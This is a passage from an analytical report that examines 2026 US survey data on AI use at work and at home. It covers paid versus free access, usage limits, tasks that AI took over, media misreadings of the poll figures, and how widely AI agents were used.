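The 50% combines people who pay for their own AI subscriptions with people who use free versions. It measures reliance on access that doesn't come from an employer, which Ipsos described in its press release as relying "solely on personal subscriptions or free access". With 373 respondents, the 90% interval runs from about 46% to 54%.

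Among work-oriented users, who were 18% of the sample, 61% did at least some of their work with AI that their employer hadn't supplied, and 44% used at least some that their employer had. Both figures include people who used both kinds. The half who relied only on non-employer access were about 9% of all adults.

Neither the Ipsos topline nor the text of Epoch AI's April report gives the share who used only free tools. CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, mistakenly put it at 38% of users in a headline. Epoch AI's 38% is the share of employed free-tier users who were work-oriented.

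The number can be estimated from other results, though. Among employed weekly users, 38% of free-tier users, 58% of self-paying subscribers and 76% of people with an employer-provided subscription were work-oriented. The share for all three groups together was 51%, according to Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). If *f*, *s* and *e* are the three groups' shares of employed weekly users, and everyone belongs to exactly one group, then

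$$38f+58s+76e=51,\qquad f+s+e=1$$

With three unknowns and two equations, the free-tier share can only be given as a range. Free-tier users would be 66% of employed weekly users if nobody paid personally, and 35% if no employer paid. Among work-oriented users alone, the range is 26% to 49%. If employers pay for one to two times as many people as pay for themselves, which fits the subscription table, the free-tier share of work-oriented users is a little over 40%.

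So a large minority of the people who used AI substantially for work probably had no paid subscription of any kind. This is a rough estimate, because each percentage behind it has sampling error. It also counts people by the subscriptions they have, not the tools they use. Someone who has Copilot through work but does all their drafting in free ChatGPT isn't counted as a free-tier user. The share who mainly use free tools for work could therefore be somewhat higher.

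### Employer access in the other polls

Epoch AI already suspected in late 2025, based on a poll by Blue Rose Research, that a substantial share of workers were using free AI tools or their own subscriptions. In the poll, 36% of weekly users said they had used AI to help with their work in the past week, but only about 18% said their job provided access to a chatbot. Another 18% didn't know.

That conclusion is plausible, but the poll supports it less firmly than it seems to. If the 18% who didn't know all had access through their job and used it, there would be no gap, and every worker in the poll could have been using an employer's chatbot. On the other hand, some people with access to a company chatbot may have used their own instead, which would make the gap larger than 18 points. The March question was better because it asked which service people had used for work.

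The two results are similar. In late 2025, the number of people with access through their job was half the number who used AI for work, and in March, 44% of work-oriented users had used AI provided by their employer. The difference between 50% and 44% isn't evidence that employers cut back, because the earlier poll counted anyone who had used AI for work even once that week, included weekly users without a job, and represented registered voters.

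In July, Epoch AI and Ipsos began separating free plans from personal paid ones. For each service a person had used for work, the questionnaire (Ipsos, 2026) asked, "what type of subscription did you use most of the time?" The answer options were a free plan, an employer-provided subscription, a personal paid subscription, both employer-provided and personal, and not sure.

Of the 1,103 employed adults in the July survey, 469 had used AI at least partly for work in the past seven days. This group is broader than the 373 in March because it includes people who used AI mostly for personal purposes and only occasionally for work. These people and their employers have less reason to pay for AI, so a share on free plans in July that was higher than the March estimate would not show that workers were moving to free tools.

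Epoch AI classifies workers who use several tools by their main one, and charts the results for all 469 workers and for five occupational groups. It also shows a combined share for employer-paid access, which includes workers who answered "both" because their employer pays for at least part of their access.

The occupation groups contain between 49 and 207 people. For a result near 50%, the 90% interval extends about 11 points either way in the smallest group and 6 in the largest. A difference between two groups of those sizes is unlikely to be chance only if it is about 13 points or more. Epoch AI advises readers to look only for large differences.

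The occupational groups are also very mixed. Computer, engineering and science jobs have their own group, but "Management, business & arts" includes marketing managers, nurses, lawyers, schoolteachers and clergy, and service jobs range from police officers to hairdressers. A hospital and an advertising agency are likely to have different policies on AI, so an average over both may not describe either one.

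Self-employed people are also hard to classify, because the July survey counted them as employed. A freelance designer who buys Claude through her own business could truthfully call the subscription either personal or employer-provided. If freelancers are more common in some occupations than in others, part of any difference between the groups may come from how freelancers interpret the question.

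For October, Epoch AI replaced the separate question for each service with one overall question about who paid. The new question is simpler to answer, but the results from late 2025, March, July and October all come from different questions. Employers may well have bought a great deal of AI over that year, but these polls can't measure how much.

### Usage limits and heavy use

AI companies limit what people can do on a free plan. When a user reaches the limit, the service may make them wait, switch them to a weaker model or ask them to pay. If many people reach these limits, that could partly explain why there are few heavy users. Ipsos asked all 1,032 weekly users how often they reached a limit.

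| Experience | Never | Once or twice a month | Weekly | Daily | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had to wait before sending more messages | 52% | 20% | 8% | 6% | 13% |
| Switched to a less capable or slower version | 57% | 10% | 5% | 3% | 25% |
| Prompted to upgrade to a paid plan to keep using it | 48% | 21% | 9% | 9% | 12% |
| Another usage limit | 53% | 13% | 8% | 5% | 20% |

Among weekly users, 34% had to wait at least occasionally, 18% noticed a switch to a weaker model, and 39% were asked to upgrade. These figures include paying subscribers, who usually have higher limits, so the shares among free-tier users are probably higher.

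People were twice as likely to be unsure whether they had been switched to a weaker model as whether they had been made to wait or prompted to upgrade. Users can tell when they have to wait, but a weaker model still answers, and someone asking for a dinner recipe may have no way of noticing the change. The 18% figure for model switches is therefore probably too low.

The "daily" answers look too high if taken literally. Nine percent of weekly users said they were asked to upgrade every day, but only 16% used AI on six or seven days a week. Some of them probably meant every time they used AI. Others may have counted an ordinary advertisement for the paid plan, or taken "had to wait" to mean waiting for the chatbot to finish its answer.

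Even so, usage limits can't explain most light use. Sixty-two percent of weekly users did no more than one or two quick tasks on their busiest day, and few free plans have limits that low. If everyone who had to wait daily or weekly because of a limit would otherwise have been a heavy user, and none of them already was, heavy users would have made up 20% of weekly users instead of 6%. This estimate leaves out people who reached a limit only once or twice a month, but it is still generous because heavy users are the most likely to run out of messages.

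Most people with paid access weren't heavy users that week. The sample contained about 62 heavy users and 490 people with paid access to at least one of the six services, so even if every heavy user had paid access, about seven in eight of those 490 weren't heavy users. Many of them had only Copilot, which they may not have wanted. But at least 60% of the 165 ChatGPT subscribers weren't heavy users either, even though their plan had higher limits than the free one.

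Limits could matter more for a smaller group of keen users. Epoch AI suggests that some workers start paying, or ask their employer to, after reaching the limits of a free plan. It also suggests the reverse, that the employer buys the subscription first and use follows. In the first case, frequent users subscribe when they reach a limit, so limits may not reduce their use for long. People can also switch to another free service when they reach the limit on one, and the average weekly user had used about 1.7 services that week.

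The later growth in near-daily use doesn't show how many near-daily users had paid access. Edelman put near-daily users at 19% of adults in August, below the 24% of March respondents who had paid access to an AI service. All of the near-daily users could have been subscribers, or most could have been on free plans.

Free plans may also lower the proportion of heavy users by attracting light ones. Someone who asks ChatGPT two questions a week would be unlikely to pay $20 a month for it.

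## Using AI for work

Ipsos asked the 719 employed weekly AI users in the March survey which description best fitted their use in the past week, to find out how they divided it between work and home.

| How they used AI in the past week | Share of employed weekly users | Approximate share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly for "personal stuff" | 46% | 16% |
| Mostly for work | 26% | 9% |
| About equally for work and personal purposes | 25% | 9% |
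| Not sure | 2% | 1% |

### What the 51% measures

Work-oriented users, who make up 51%, are the people who used AI mostly for work and those who divided their use equally. In its April report, Epoch AI described them as using AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, but shortened this in the title to "half of employed AI users now use it for work". Ipsos wrote in its press release that 51% use AI "at least partly for work purposes".

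Using AI partly for work is a much looser criterion than the one behind the 51%, because it also includes people who used AI mainly at home and only once or twice for their job.

Some employed weekly users who used AI mostly for personal purposes, or weren't sure, also used it at work. Among all employed weekly users, 20% said that AI now does parts of their job. Work-oriented users make up 51% of employed weekly users, and 27% of them said this, which accounts for about 14 of the 20 points. The other 6 points must come from the remaining users, about one in eight of whom said AI does parts of their job. At least 57% of employed weekly users therefore used AI at work. The real share is probably higher, since people can use AI at work without handing over any part of their job.

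In Pew's February survey (Gottfried et al.), 63% of employed chatbot users similarly said they used chatbots for tasks at work. Pew didn't ask about a specific period, so its figure should be somewhat higher than one for a single week.

The 51% also reflects the balance between work and personal use, not the amount of either. A receptionist whose only question to AI all week was about a customer's invoice used it mostly for work, while a consultant who used it for an hour a day at work and two hours every evening for personal chats did not. The 51% would therefore be a poor way to track work use over time, because it could fall while people used AI more at work if their personal use grew faster.

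Ipsos did not define "work" in March. In July, it told respondents that "work" meant tasks for their main paid job, and in October Epoch AI widened the definition to anything people do to earn money, including informal businesses. A nurse who sells cakes at weekends and writes the advertisements with ChatGPT would count as using AI for work under the October definition but not the July one.

### Paid access and work use

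Work-oriented users made up 38% of employed free-tier users, 58% of people who paid for their own subscription and 76% of people with an employer-provided subscription. Epoch AI summarized this as a link between paid access and "more intensive workplace use", although the question didn't measure intensity.

The gaps are probably too large to be due to chance. Epoch AI's report doesn't give group sizes, but the earlier estimate of the free-tier share implies that the sample had 160 to 195 people with employer-provided subscriptions and 100 to 160 who paid for their own. The 18-point gap between those two groups would then have a margin of error of about 9 or 10 points at 90% confidence.

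Part of the gap exists because employers provide AI subscriptions for work. Someone whose only AI is Copilot in a company copy of Word will almost automatically be a work-oriented user. It is more surprising that 24% of people with employer-provided access were not work-oriented users. Many of them may have Copilot because it came with Microsoft 365, ignore it, and use free ChatGPT at home. Bundling could therefore make the work-oriented share, 76%, higher or lower than it would be if employers bought AI only for people who wanted it.

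Epoch AI suggests that either an employer's purchase leads to the work use or frequent use leads to the subscription, but it doesn't choose between the two explanations. Employers can increase AI use, as the medical-device company did when it set its staff a monthly quota of queries. In a poll for Google's AI Works for America program, Ipsos found that workers whose employers offered both AI tools and guidance were 2.5 times more likely to use AI. However, only 27% of workers said their organization provided AI tools.

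Gallup's surveys of employees suggest that much AI use at work began before employers bought AI tools. Kemp (2026), in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, reported that 50% of employees used AI in their role in February, while only 41% said their organization had adopted it. So at least 9% of employees were using AI at work without knowing of any adoption by their employer. In the next quarter, according to Kemp (2026), in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, the share reporting adoption rose by six points, but the share using AI and the share using it frequently each rose by only two. If company adoption quickly turned non-users into users, individual use should have grown more. But people may take longer than a quarter to change how they work.

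Subscribers who paid for their own plans were 20 percentage points more likely than free-tier users to be work-oriented. An employer's purchase can't explain that difference, so the difference also supports the explanation that frequent use comes first.

People's occupations could also produce the whole pattern, even if subscriptions didn't change anyone's behavior. Suppose that 80% of employed AI users in office jobs are work-oriented, compared with 20% of those in other jobs, whatever kind of access they have. If office workers were 30% of free-tier users, 63% of self-paying subscribers and 93% of people with employer-provided subscriptions, the work-oriented shares would be 38%, 58% and 76%, as in the survey.

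The example uses invented numbers, but occupation clearly matters. Kemp (2025), in *AI Use at Work Rises*, found that 76% of employees in technology used AI, compared with 45% of all employees. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, found that employees who use AI are more likely to already have good jobs. Employers have more reason to buy AI for a software developer than for a cook, and the developer would probably use it more for work even if the employer didn't buy it.

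The obvious first test would be to compare people within the same occupation. Outsiders can no longer do this with the March data because Epoch AI removed the industry and occupation columns from its public file in August. The July survey also recorded occupations, but Ipsos asked about subscriptions only if people had used an AI service for work, so the answers exclude everyone who used AI only for personal purposes.

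Even a comparison within occupations wouldn't show whether the subscription or the work use came first. Ipsos could find out by interviewing the same panel members twice, several months apart, and checking whether those who gained a subscription in between had already been using AI for work. The best evidence would come from a company that had too few licenses for everyone and gave them out by lottery, because any later difference between winners and losers would be an effect of access.

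### Tasks taken over and new tasks

Ipsos asked employed weekly users whether an AI service now does "parts of your job that you used to do yourself". It then asked whether they had started "new tasks at work that you wouldn't have done without AI services".

| Change at work | Employed weekly users (719 people) | Work-oriented users (373 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI took over parts of the job | 20% | 27% |
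| AI led to new tasks | 15% | 21% |

Among all employed weekly users, 74% said that AI had not taken over any part of their job, and 79% said that it had not led to new tasks. On each question, 6% weren't sure.

Among work-oriented users, nearly half of those with new tasks said that AI had taken over none of their old ones. Based on Epoch AI's figures, an estimated 11% of work-oriented users had both gained new tasks and lost old ones to AI, 16% had only lost tasks, and 10% had only gained them. About 63% reported neither change, even in this group, which uses AI most for work.

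Epoch AI calls the first change "task automation" and the second "task augmentation". Its example of automation is an employee who has AI summarize a document instead of reading it, and its example of augmentation is an employee who can't program but analyzes data with AI's help. Both examples are illustrations, since the survey didn't ask people which tasks had changed.

The term "augmentation" usually also covers doing the same work faster or better, which Ipsos didn't ask about. An accountant who still prepares every tax return herself, but in half the time because AI checks her figures, could truthfully answer no to both questions. So the 15% probably leaves out the most common way AI helps people at work.

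The 20% figure has the opposite problem, because "parts of your job" can be any size. Someone who no longer types up the minutes of a weekly meeting, and may be glad to have the time back, counts the same as a translator who now only corrects AI's drafts and may soon have less paid work.

### The "20% of full-time workers" headline

The headline on NBC News Clone's copy of the NBC News story states that AI has replaced work for 20% of full-time US employees. Wilkins repeated the figure in *Research Finds That AI Has Already Replaced Work*, an article for the technology news site Futurism with a headline about "20 percent of jobs".

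Ipsos asked only people who had used AI in the past week, so the 20% isn't a share of all workers. It probably isn't a share of only full-time workers either, because the topline describes the group as employed, and Epoch AI counted both full-time and part-time workers as employed in the October survey. The line below NBC's headline correctly described the group for the 15% with new tasks as "employees who had used AI in the previous week", but it didn't use the right group for the 20%.

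A rough estimate for all workers depends on how many of the March respondents had jobs. In Pew's February survey, 59% of adults worked for pay, and in July 63% of Ipsos' respondents were employed, counting the self-employed. Those shares would mean that about 1,190 to 1,280 of the 2,021 people in the March survey had jobs. About 144 people said that AI now does parts of their job, which is 11% or 12% of workers. By the same estimate, 8% or 9% reported new tasks.

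These figures are minimums, because someone who used AI in February but not in the survey week could have handed a task to AI without being asked about it. But for the headline to be right, a fifth of the workers who had used no AI that week would also have to say that an AI service was doing part of their job, which seems very unlikely.

Nicholas Miailhe, an AI policy expert at the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, told NBC News that with one in five workers reporting replacement, "we can start talking about labor market restructuring happening in real time". He also thought that replacement seemed to be "outpacing augmentation", and that governments had less time to respond than most of them realized.

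More people reported replaced tasks than new ones, and the gap is probably too large to be chance. But a single survey can't show that replacement is outpacing augmentation, and this one counts people rather than the amount of work that changed. The comparison also depends on a narrow definition of augmentation as doing new tasks. If Ipsos had asked whether AI helped people do existing tasks faster, more people could easily have reported augmentation than replacement.

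AI can also take over tasks without eliminating jobs. If 11% or 12% of American workers had handed part of their job to AI, that would be roughly 18 million people. The NBC News story reported a Goldman Sachs estimate from the same week that AI was eliminating about 16,000 jobs a month after allowing for augmentation, or fewer than 200,000 a year. The survey could be an early sign of larger losses, but most people whose tasks had changed still had their jobs. The 719 respondents would not include anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another.

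In Gallup's February data, employees in organizations that had adopted AI were more likely than others to report job cuts (23%, compared with 16%), but also more likely to report hiring (34%, compared with 28%). In organizations with at least 10,000 employees, however, slightly more employees reported cuts than hiring where AI had been adopted, while considerably more reported hiring than cuts where it hadn't. Kemp doesn't show that AI caused this difference, and large companies that cut staff may also be more likely to look for savings from AI.

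Caroline Falkman Olsson, who helped lead the research at Epoch AI, was more cautious than Miailhe. She told NBC News that people reported both automation and augmentation, but that it would take more detailed research to understand which tasks were changing.

### Why other surveys give different shares of workers

Estimates of the share of American workers who use AI range from about a fifth to more than three-fifths in surveys from late 2025 and 2026, mostly because the survey questions differ.

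| Survey | What counts | Date | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | AI in their role at least a few times a year | August 2025 | 45% |
| Pew Research Center | At least "some" of their work done with AI | September 2025 | 21% |
| Pew Research Center | Any of their work done with AI, even if "not much" | September 2025 | 48% |
| Gallup | AI in their role at least a few times a year | February 2026 | 50% |
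| Gallup | AI in their role daily | February 2026 | 13% |
| Pew Research Center | Ever using chatbots for tasks at work | February 2026 | 38% |
| Ipsos for Epoch AI | Work-oriented use in the past week | March 2026 | about 30% |
| Ipsos for Groundwork | Any AI use at work, even if "rarely" | June 2026 | 62% |
| Ipsos for Epoch AI | Use at least partly for work in the past seven days | July 2026 | about 43% |

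The figures for March and July are estimates from unweighted counts. The March figure also relies on the estimate of how many respondents had jobs.

Pew Research Center asked workers "how much of your work is done with AI?" (*American Trends Panel Wave 178*, 2025). Two percent answered "most" and 19% "some", for a total of 21%. Epoch AI cited this finding in its April report as roughly one in five workers who "used AI on the job", and cautioned that it wasn't directly comparable with its own results. The one-in-five figure leaves out the 27% who answered "not much". They presumably used AI a little, since they could have chosen "none", as 38% did.

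Counting them raises Pew's figure to 48%, close to the 45% that Gallup had found a month earlier. The apparent gap between the two organizations comes mostly from how much AI use each requires before counting someone as a user. Gallup counts someone who used AI for three emails in a year, while Pew's 21% leaves out many people who use it every week for a small part of their work. Pew also didn't ask the 12% of workers who had heard nothing about AI in the workplace, which may have lowered its figures slightly.

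The lowest answer on a scale can make a similar difference. In June, Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) offered workers aged 18 to 75 "rarely" as an answer, and 23% chose it. That brought the total who used AI at work to 62%, compared with 52% in Gallup's survey for the second quarter. Frequent use was nearly the same in both surveys, with 29% using AI at work at least a few times a week in the Ipsos survey and 30% in Gallup's. People who tried AI once may choose "rarely" even if they wouldn't say that they use it a few times a year.

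Measures of regular use are therefore easier to compare across surveys than measures of any use. Even estimates from a single survey series can fluctuate. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reported that Harvard University's tracker rose from 40.7% in November to 45.2% in May. By August it had fallen to 40.5%. It seems unlikely that millions of workers gave up AI over the summer, so some of the change probably comes from holidays or differences between samples.

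The March survey's 51% is not comparable with any of these figures because it is a share of employed people who had used AI that week. As a share of all workers, the same group was about 30%. Comparing the 51% with Pew's 21% could make it seem that AI use at work had more than doubled in six months.

### Ten work tasks in July

Epoch AI's July survey provided some of the detail that the March survey lacked. Ipsos showed employed adults ten tasks, which Epoch AI had chosen from O\*NET to represent common office work, and asked which were a regular part of their job. For each task they selected, respondents said whether they did it without AI, used AI for some of it, or had AI do most or all of it "instead of me". They could also answer that they had tried AI and stopped, or had never tried it.

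| Task | Share of people doing the task who use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Designing computer systems or software | 57% |
| Analyzing data | 46% |
| Reading documents for work | 39% |
| Maintaining records | 25% |

Of the ten tasks, records had the lowest share and system design the highest. In most cases AI did only part of the task. Epoch AI found that AI did most or all of it for 10% of people who design systems or software, and for fewer than 7% of those who do each of the other tasks. The 10% figure is imprecise because few workers design software. If 200 of the 1,103 respondents did, the 90% interval would run from about 7% to 14%.

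Given these results, people who said in March that AI had taken over parts of their job were probably describing pieces of tasks more often than whole ones. The July survey covers all workers who do a task, including those who don't use AI, so its percentages should be lower than the March figures for the same amount of change.

Epoch AI reports that workers used 66% of AI outputs with at most minor edits, including 6% with no changes. Another 27% needed significant changes, and 5% needed major rework or had to be mostly redone.

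"Outputs" is slightly misleading here because the survey counted one answer per task, not individual documents. Ipsos asked how much people "usually need to edit or change the result" for each task, so someone who writes 50 reports a month with AI has the same weight as someone who writes one. The question also went only to people who were still using AI for the task. The 66% would be lower if it included those who gave up because they had to correct too much.

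Light editing doesn't prove that the results were good, since a worker who trusts AI too much and a worker who gets excellent drafts would both report few changes. Epoch AI makes a similar point and found no consistent relationship between how much people edited and whether they saved time.

People spent less time than before on 37% of the tasks for which AI did part of the work, and on 53% of those for which it did most or all. About one in six tasks took longer. The questionnaire has no direct question about time saved, so Epoch AI presumably compared the weekly hours people reported for before and after they started using AI. People reported these hours in broad ranges, such as "more than 1 hour but less than 5 hours", so someone who cut a task from four hours to two would appear to have saved nothing. The survey probably missed many smaller savings this way, as well as some smaller increases.

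The ten tasks also leave out writing, the most common use of AI at work. Kemp reported that in Gallup's survey for the second quarter of 2026, 51% of employees who used AI used it for writing and editing, compared with 16% for coding. A manager who uses AI only to draft emails might therefore have had to report no AI use for any of the ten tasks.

Epoch AI's headline result was that 20% of employed adults said AI now mostly or entirely handles a task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was data analysis (7.1%), followed by reading documents (5.7%) and maintaining records (5.3%). Epoch AI cautions that this doesn't necessarily mean that anyone lost their job.

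Ipsos put the July question to all employed adults, so this 20% describes one in five workers, unlike the 20% from March. The July question was also about other people's work, while the March question was about the respondent's own. Because people answered for their whole team, five colleagues who stopped using the same freelance analyst could each have reported it, even though AI had taken over only one person's work.

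## What the "one in twelve" figure for AI agents counts

An AI agent is a system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program. In July, Epoch AI asked workers whether AI now handles tasks they used to give to other people, but not whether it does them on its own. The March survey had one item about agents, in a checklist of ways people had "ever interacted with an AI service". According to Ipsos, 9% of weekly AI users ticked "Used an AI system that autonomously completed tasks (e.g., autonomous AI agent)", the least common of the seven ways listed.

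Renan Araujo, director of programs at the nonprofit Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told NBC News that "One in 12 Americans" had used an autonomous agent. One in twelve is 8.3%, close to the 8% that NBC reported, but that 8% was a share of AI users. Only half of adults were weekly AI users, so the share of all adults was about 4%, or one in 25. Using the topline's 9% instead gives about one in 22.

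### How the figure changed in the retelling

NBC News reported that 8% of AI users "had engaged an AI agent in the past week", according to the copy of its story on NBC News Clone. The group is right but the period is wrong, because Ipsos asked what people had ever done. The share of weekly users who used an agent in the survey week can't be higher than the published figure and is probably well below it.

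Araujo gave the correct period but the wrong group. One in twelve US adults would be about 22 million people, while the survey's figures imply 11 or 12 million. Araujo was also struck by how quickly use had grown, since the capability "was not available two years ago". A single survey can't measure growth, but few people can have used an agent much before 2025. OpenAI released Codex, its coding agent, only in April of that year.

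The true share of adults who had ever used an agent may be somewhat above 4%, because Ipsos asked only people who had used AI that week. If about 18% of AI users had not used it in the previous week, as Bick and colleagues found in 2024, about 11% of adults were lapsed or infrequent users in March 2026. If they were as likely as weekly users to have tried an agent, which is a generous assumption, they would add one percentage point, for a total of 5% to 5.5%. "One in 12 Americans" would be right only if agents were as common among all adults who had used no AI that week as among those who had.

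It would also be wrong to describe the figure as "one in twelve workers." Ipsos asked weekly users about agents whether or not they were employed, and the topline has no separate figure for workers. But 9% of the 1,032 asked is about 93 people, and an estimated 1,190 to 1,280 of the survey's respondents were employed. Even if all 93 had jobs, they would be at most one in 13 workers. If they were employed at the same rate as other weekly users, they would be about one in 19.

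One of NBC's margins of error also looks wrong. NBC gave 1.5 points either way for the 8%, which is about right at 90% confidence. For the 49% of AI users who had used AI to search the web, it gave 1.6 points, but the margin should be about 2.6. The 1.6 matches the standard error, which has to be multiplied by 1.645 to give a 90% margin, so someone probably copied the wrong column.

### A figure based on 93 people

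The 90% interval for the 9% in the topline is about 7.6% to 10.6% of weekly users by Epoch AI's formula, or about 4% to 5% of adults. That is reasonably precise for such a small share, but a few false answers could shift the figure nearly as much as sampling error.

The most obviously suspect answers are those of the 25 respondents who claimed a subscription to the fictitious service. If all 25 were weekly AI users who had also ticked the agent item, removing them would leave 68 agent users out of 1,007, or just under 7%. If all 25 were weekly users but none had ticked it, removing them would raise the share slightly, to 9.2%. Some of the 25 may not have been weekly users, in which case removing them would change the share less.

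Epoch AI did remove the 25 suspect respondents, which is the most likely reason why NBC's figure is 8% and the topline's is 9%. The gap could be tiny, because 8.6% and 8.4% also round to 9% and 8%. But if the 25 had ticked the agent item at the same rate as everyone else, removing them would not have changed the share. The share who had used AI to search the web moved the other way, from 48% in the topline to 49% in NBC's story. This would be expected if the suspect respondents ticked boxes more or less at random, although rounding could also explain it.

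Random answers inflate rare behaviors most. Suppose a share *c* of respondents answer carelessly, and a share *q* of those careless people tick a particular box. If *p* is the true share among everyone else, the published share will be

$$(1-c)\,p+c\,q$$

which differs from *p* by *c*(*q* − *p*). The error is positive when *p* is smaller than *q*, and it grows as *p* gets closer to zero. The table shows the effect if 25 of the 1,032 weekly users were careless and half of them ticked any given box.

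| True share | Published share | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79.3% | 1% lower |
| 50% | 50.0% | none |
| 8% | 9.0% | 13% higher |
| 2% | 3.2% | 58% higher |

The same few people who barely affect the figure for looking up information can therefore add a full point to the figure for agents.

The invented social media platform in Mercer's study is the extreme case, because all of the 6% who claimed to use it were wrong. If those people had said yes to every platform, a real platform used by 60% of the other respondents would have come out at 62%, an error nobody would have noticed.

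Honest misunderstandings can inflate the count in the same way as careless answers. About 940 weekly users did not tick the agent item. If 2% of people who have never used an agent tick the box by mistake, that adds about 19 false agent users, a fifth of the agent users counted. If 2% of real agent users overlook the box, the count loses only two people. Real agent users would have to miss the box about ten times as often as other people tick it wrongly for the errors to cancel out.

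The "one in twelve" figure may undercount agent use, because some respondents will have missed boxes on the checklist and many people may not know that something they used was an agent.

### What a respondent might count

Ipsos didn't explain what an autonomous AI system was. The only example it gave, "autonomous AI agent", doesn't help someone who doesn't already know the term.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and several universities, uses a fuller definition. It defines agentic tools as those that let people delegate multi-step tasks to AI systems that can use other software, inspect files, run commands, and create or change documents without help. Araujo described an agent to NBC as software that "takes actions on your behalf" instead of only answering questions. These two definitions and the survey's wording classify some common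 uses of AI differently.

A chatbot asked which local pharmacies are open on Sunday might run three searches, open several pages and write an answer. It would have used outside tools without being told how, but most people would see this as an ordinary question and answer. The checklist also had a separate box for web search, which 48% of weekly users ticked. If one in ten of them thought the search was also "autonomous" and ticked the agent item, they would account for about 50 of the 93 people who ticked it.

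Research tools are harder to classify. A user might ask one to compare heat pumps and, ten minutes later, get a long report based on dozens of websites. The tool plans the work itself, so it fits the survey's wording and the researchers' definition of an agent. It less clearly fits Araujo's definition, because it only reads pages and writes about them. Respondents who use such tools could easily have ticked web search but not the agent box.

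Coding agents, such as Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, meet all of these definitions of an agent. They read a program's files, change them, run tests and try again if the tests fail. Their users are also the people most likely to know the word "agent", but a programmer who approves every command might say that the system wasn't working autonomously.

A browser that finds a restaurant and books a table is the example most people would recognize and the one that best fits the idea of an agent acting for its user. But such browsers may stop to ask the user to confirm a booking or payment, and may fail partway through. Ipsos asked about systems that had "completed" tasks, so someone who gave up on the browser and made the booking by hand should not have ticked the box.

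The wording could also include tools that nobody in the industry would call agents. A chatbot that writes a cover letter from a one-sentence prompt has completed a task without further help. Someone could say the same of an image generator or a phone assistant that sets a timer.

Many respondents would have had trouble making these distinctions. MediaPost's *Growth Of Sophisticated AI Use By Consumers Lags* (2026) describes research by National Research Group which found that most AI users don't really know what AI is or what it could do for them beyond basic search. Others may use agents without noticing. Forward Future's *Why don't people care about AI agents yet* suggests that perhaps most people were never meant to "use AI agents", only to use products. Someone whose email program sorts messages and drafts replies overnight may not think of it as an agent.

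The 9% is probably too high for agents in Araujo's sense, which act on a person's behalf, because far more people could have ticked the box by mistake than could have left it blank by mistake. The figure is far too low if every research tool and every chatbot that plans its own searches counts as an agent.

A better question would ask about particular actions instead of using the word "agent". Ipsos could ask whether, in the past seven days, an AI service had bought something, sent a message, changed files or run a program for the respondent, and whether the respondent had approved each step. People can remember whether a chatbot sent an email for them, and they would not have to decide whether it had been autonomous.

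### Codex and other agents for work

Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) dates the shift to agents to the beginning of 2026, when ordinary people began to let Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw control their browsers, manage their calendars and edit their files. The March survey took place only about two months later, so it measured agent use at an early stage.

OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (June 2, 2026) reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, over six times as many as when its desktop app came out in February. Codex must therefore have had about 800,000 weekly users worldwide in February. The survey implies that 11 or 12 million Americans had used an agent by early March.

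The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the survey also counted people who had tried an agent once and stopped, and Codex was only one of several agents. But even if every Codex user in February had been American, they would have been less than a tenth of the survey's agent users. The rest must have used other agents, tried one and stopped, or reported using an agent when they had used something else. The last group was probably large.

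Use has grown quickly since then. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. Later in the year, OpenAI said that Codex and its newer ChatGPT Work agent together had about 10 million weekly users. ChatGPT already had far more in mid-2025, with over 700 million weekly users.

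Developers still accounted for most of the growth in Codex users. In June, about 20% of users, or roughly a million people worldwide, were what OpenAI calls knowledge workers, who use Codex mainly to produce documents such as reports, spreadsheets and contracts. Their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers, but from a much lower starting point. They aren't the general public either, since a financial analyst who builds spreadsheets with Codex has little in common with a retired person who might want help with a gas bill.

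The people who do use Codex have begun to rely on it for larger jobs. More than 10% of users manage at least three Codex agents at once at some point each week. Since the start of the year, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours has grown nearly tenfold. Axios notes that a model estimated these hours, using a 0.1% random sample of individual users who let OpenAI train on their queries. The starting share may also have been very small.

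Agent use is very high at OpenAI itself, where nearly all staff use Codex and it has largely replaced ChatGPT for their work. In June 2026, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much text with the two tools as in November 2025. But OpenAI's employees can use its products freely and have strong reasons to try them, so they are a poor guide to what other offices will do. Johnston and colleagues, who all work for OpenAI or were paid by it as contractors, found lower and more uneven adoption outside the company.

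Epoch AI's later polls offer little to compare with the March item. The closest is the July poll of workers, which asked about tasks that AI does mostly or entirely. That question doesn't measure agent use, because a worker can let AI do most of a task by pasting a table into an ordinary chatbot and using the analysis it returns, and a programmer can use an agent for only a small part of a large project. None of the changes Epoch AI lists for its October questions concerns agents.

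### Shopping, rides and the general public

The evidence on consumers is contradictory. In March, the consultancy EY (2026) reported that 10% of its respondents had used AI agents to buy products. This is more than double the share of US adults who reported using any kind of agent in the Epoch AI–Ipsos survey that month, even though buying products is only one of many uses.

Companies that take orders from AI agents report very few of them. According to Olson (2026), in *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem*, Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries during the week of Halloween. Agents ordered about 500 of the food deliveries and four of the rides. Brodzinski (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not Your Next Customer*, says there were four rides in a whole quarter, but the number is negligible either way. DoorDash, which makes about 10 million deliveries a day, received several hundred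 agent orders in a quarter.

These counts may understate agent use. An agent that clicks through Uber's website in a customer's browser could look like the customer, and people may prefer to use agents for purchases that take more effort than ordering a pizza. Still, if one in ten US adults, or about 27 million people, had bought something through an agent, it would be surprising that so few had ever ordered dinner that way. EY's respondents may have been thinking of automatic reorders or a chatbot's product recommendations, and careless answers may also have inflated the figure.

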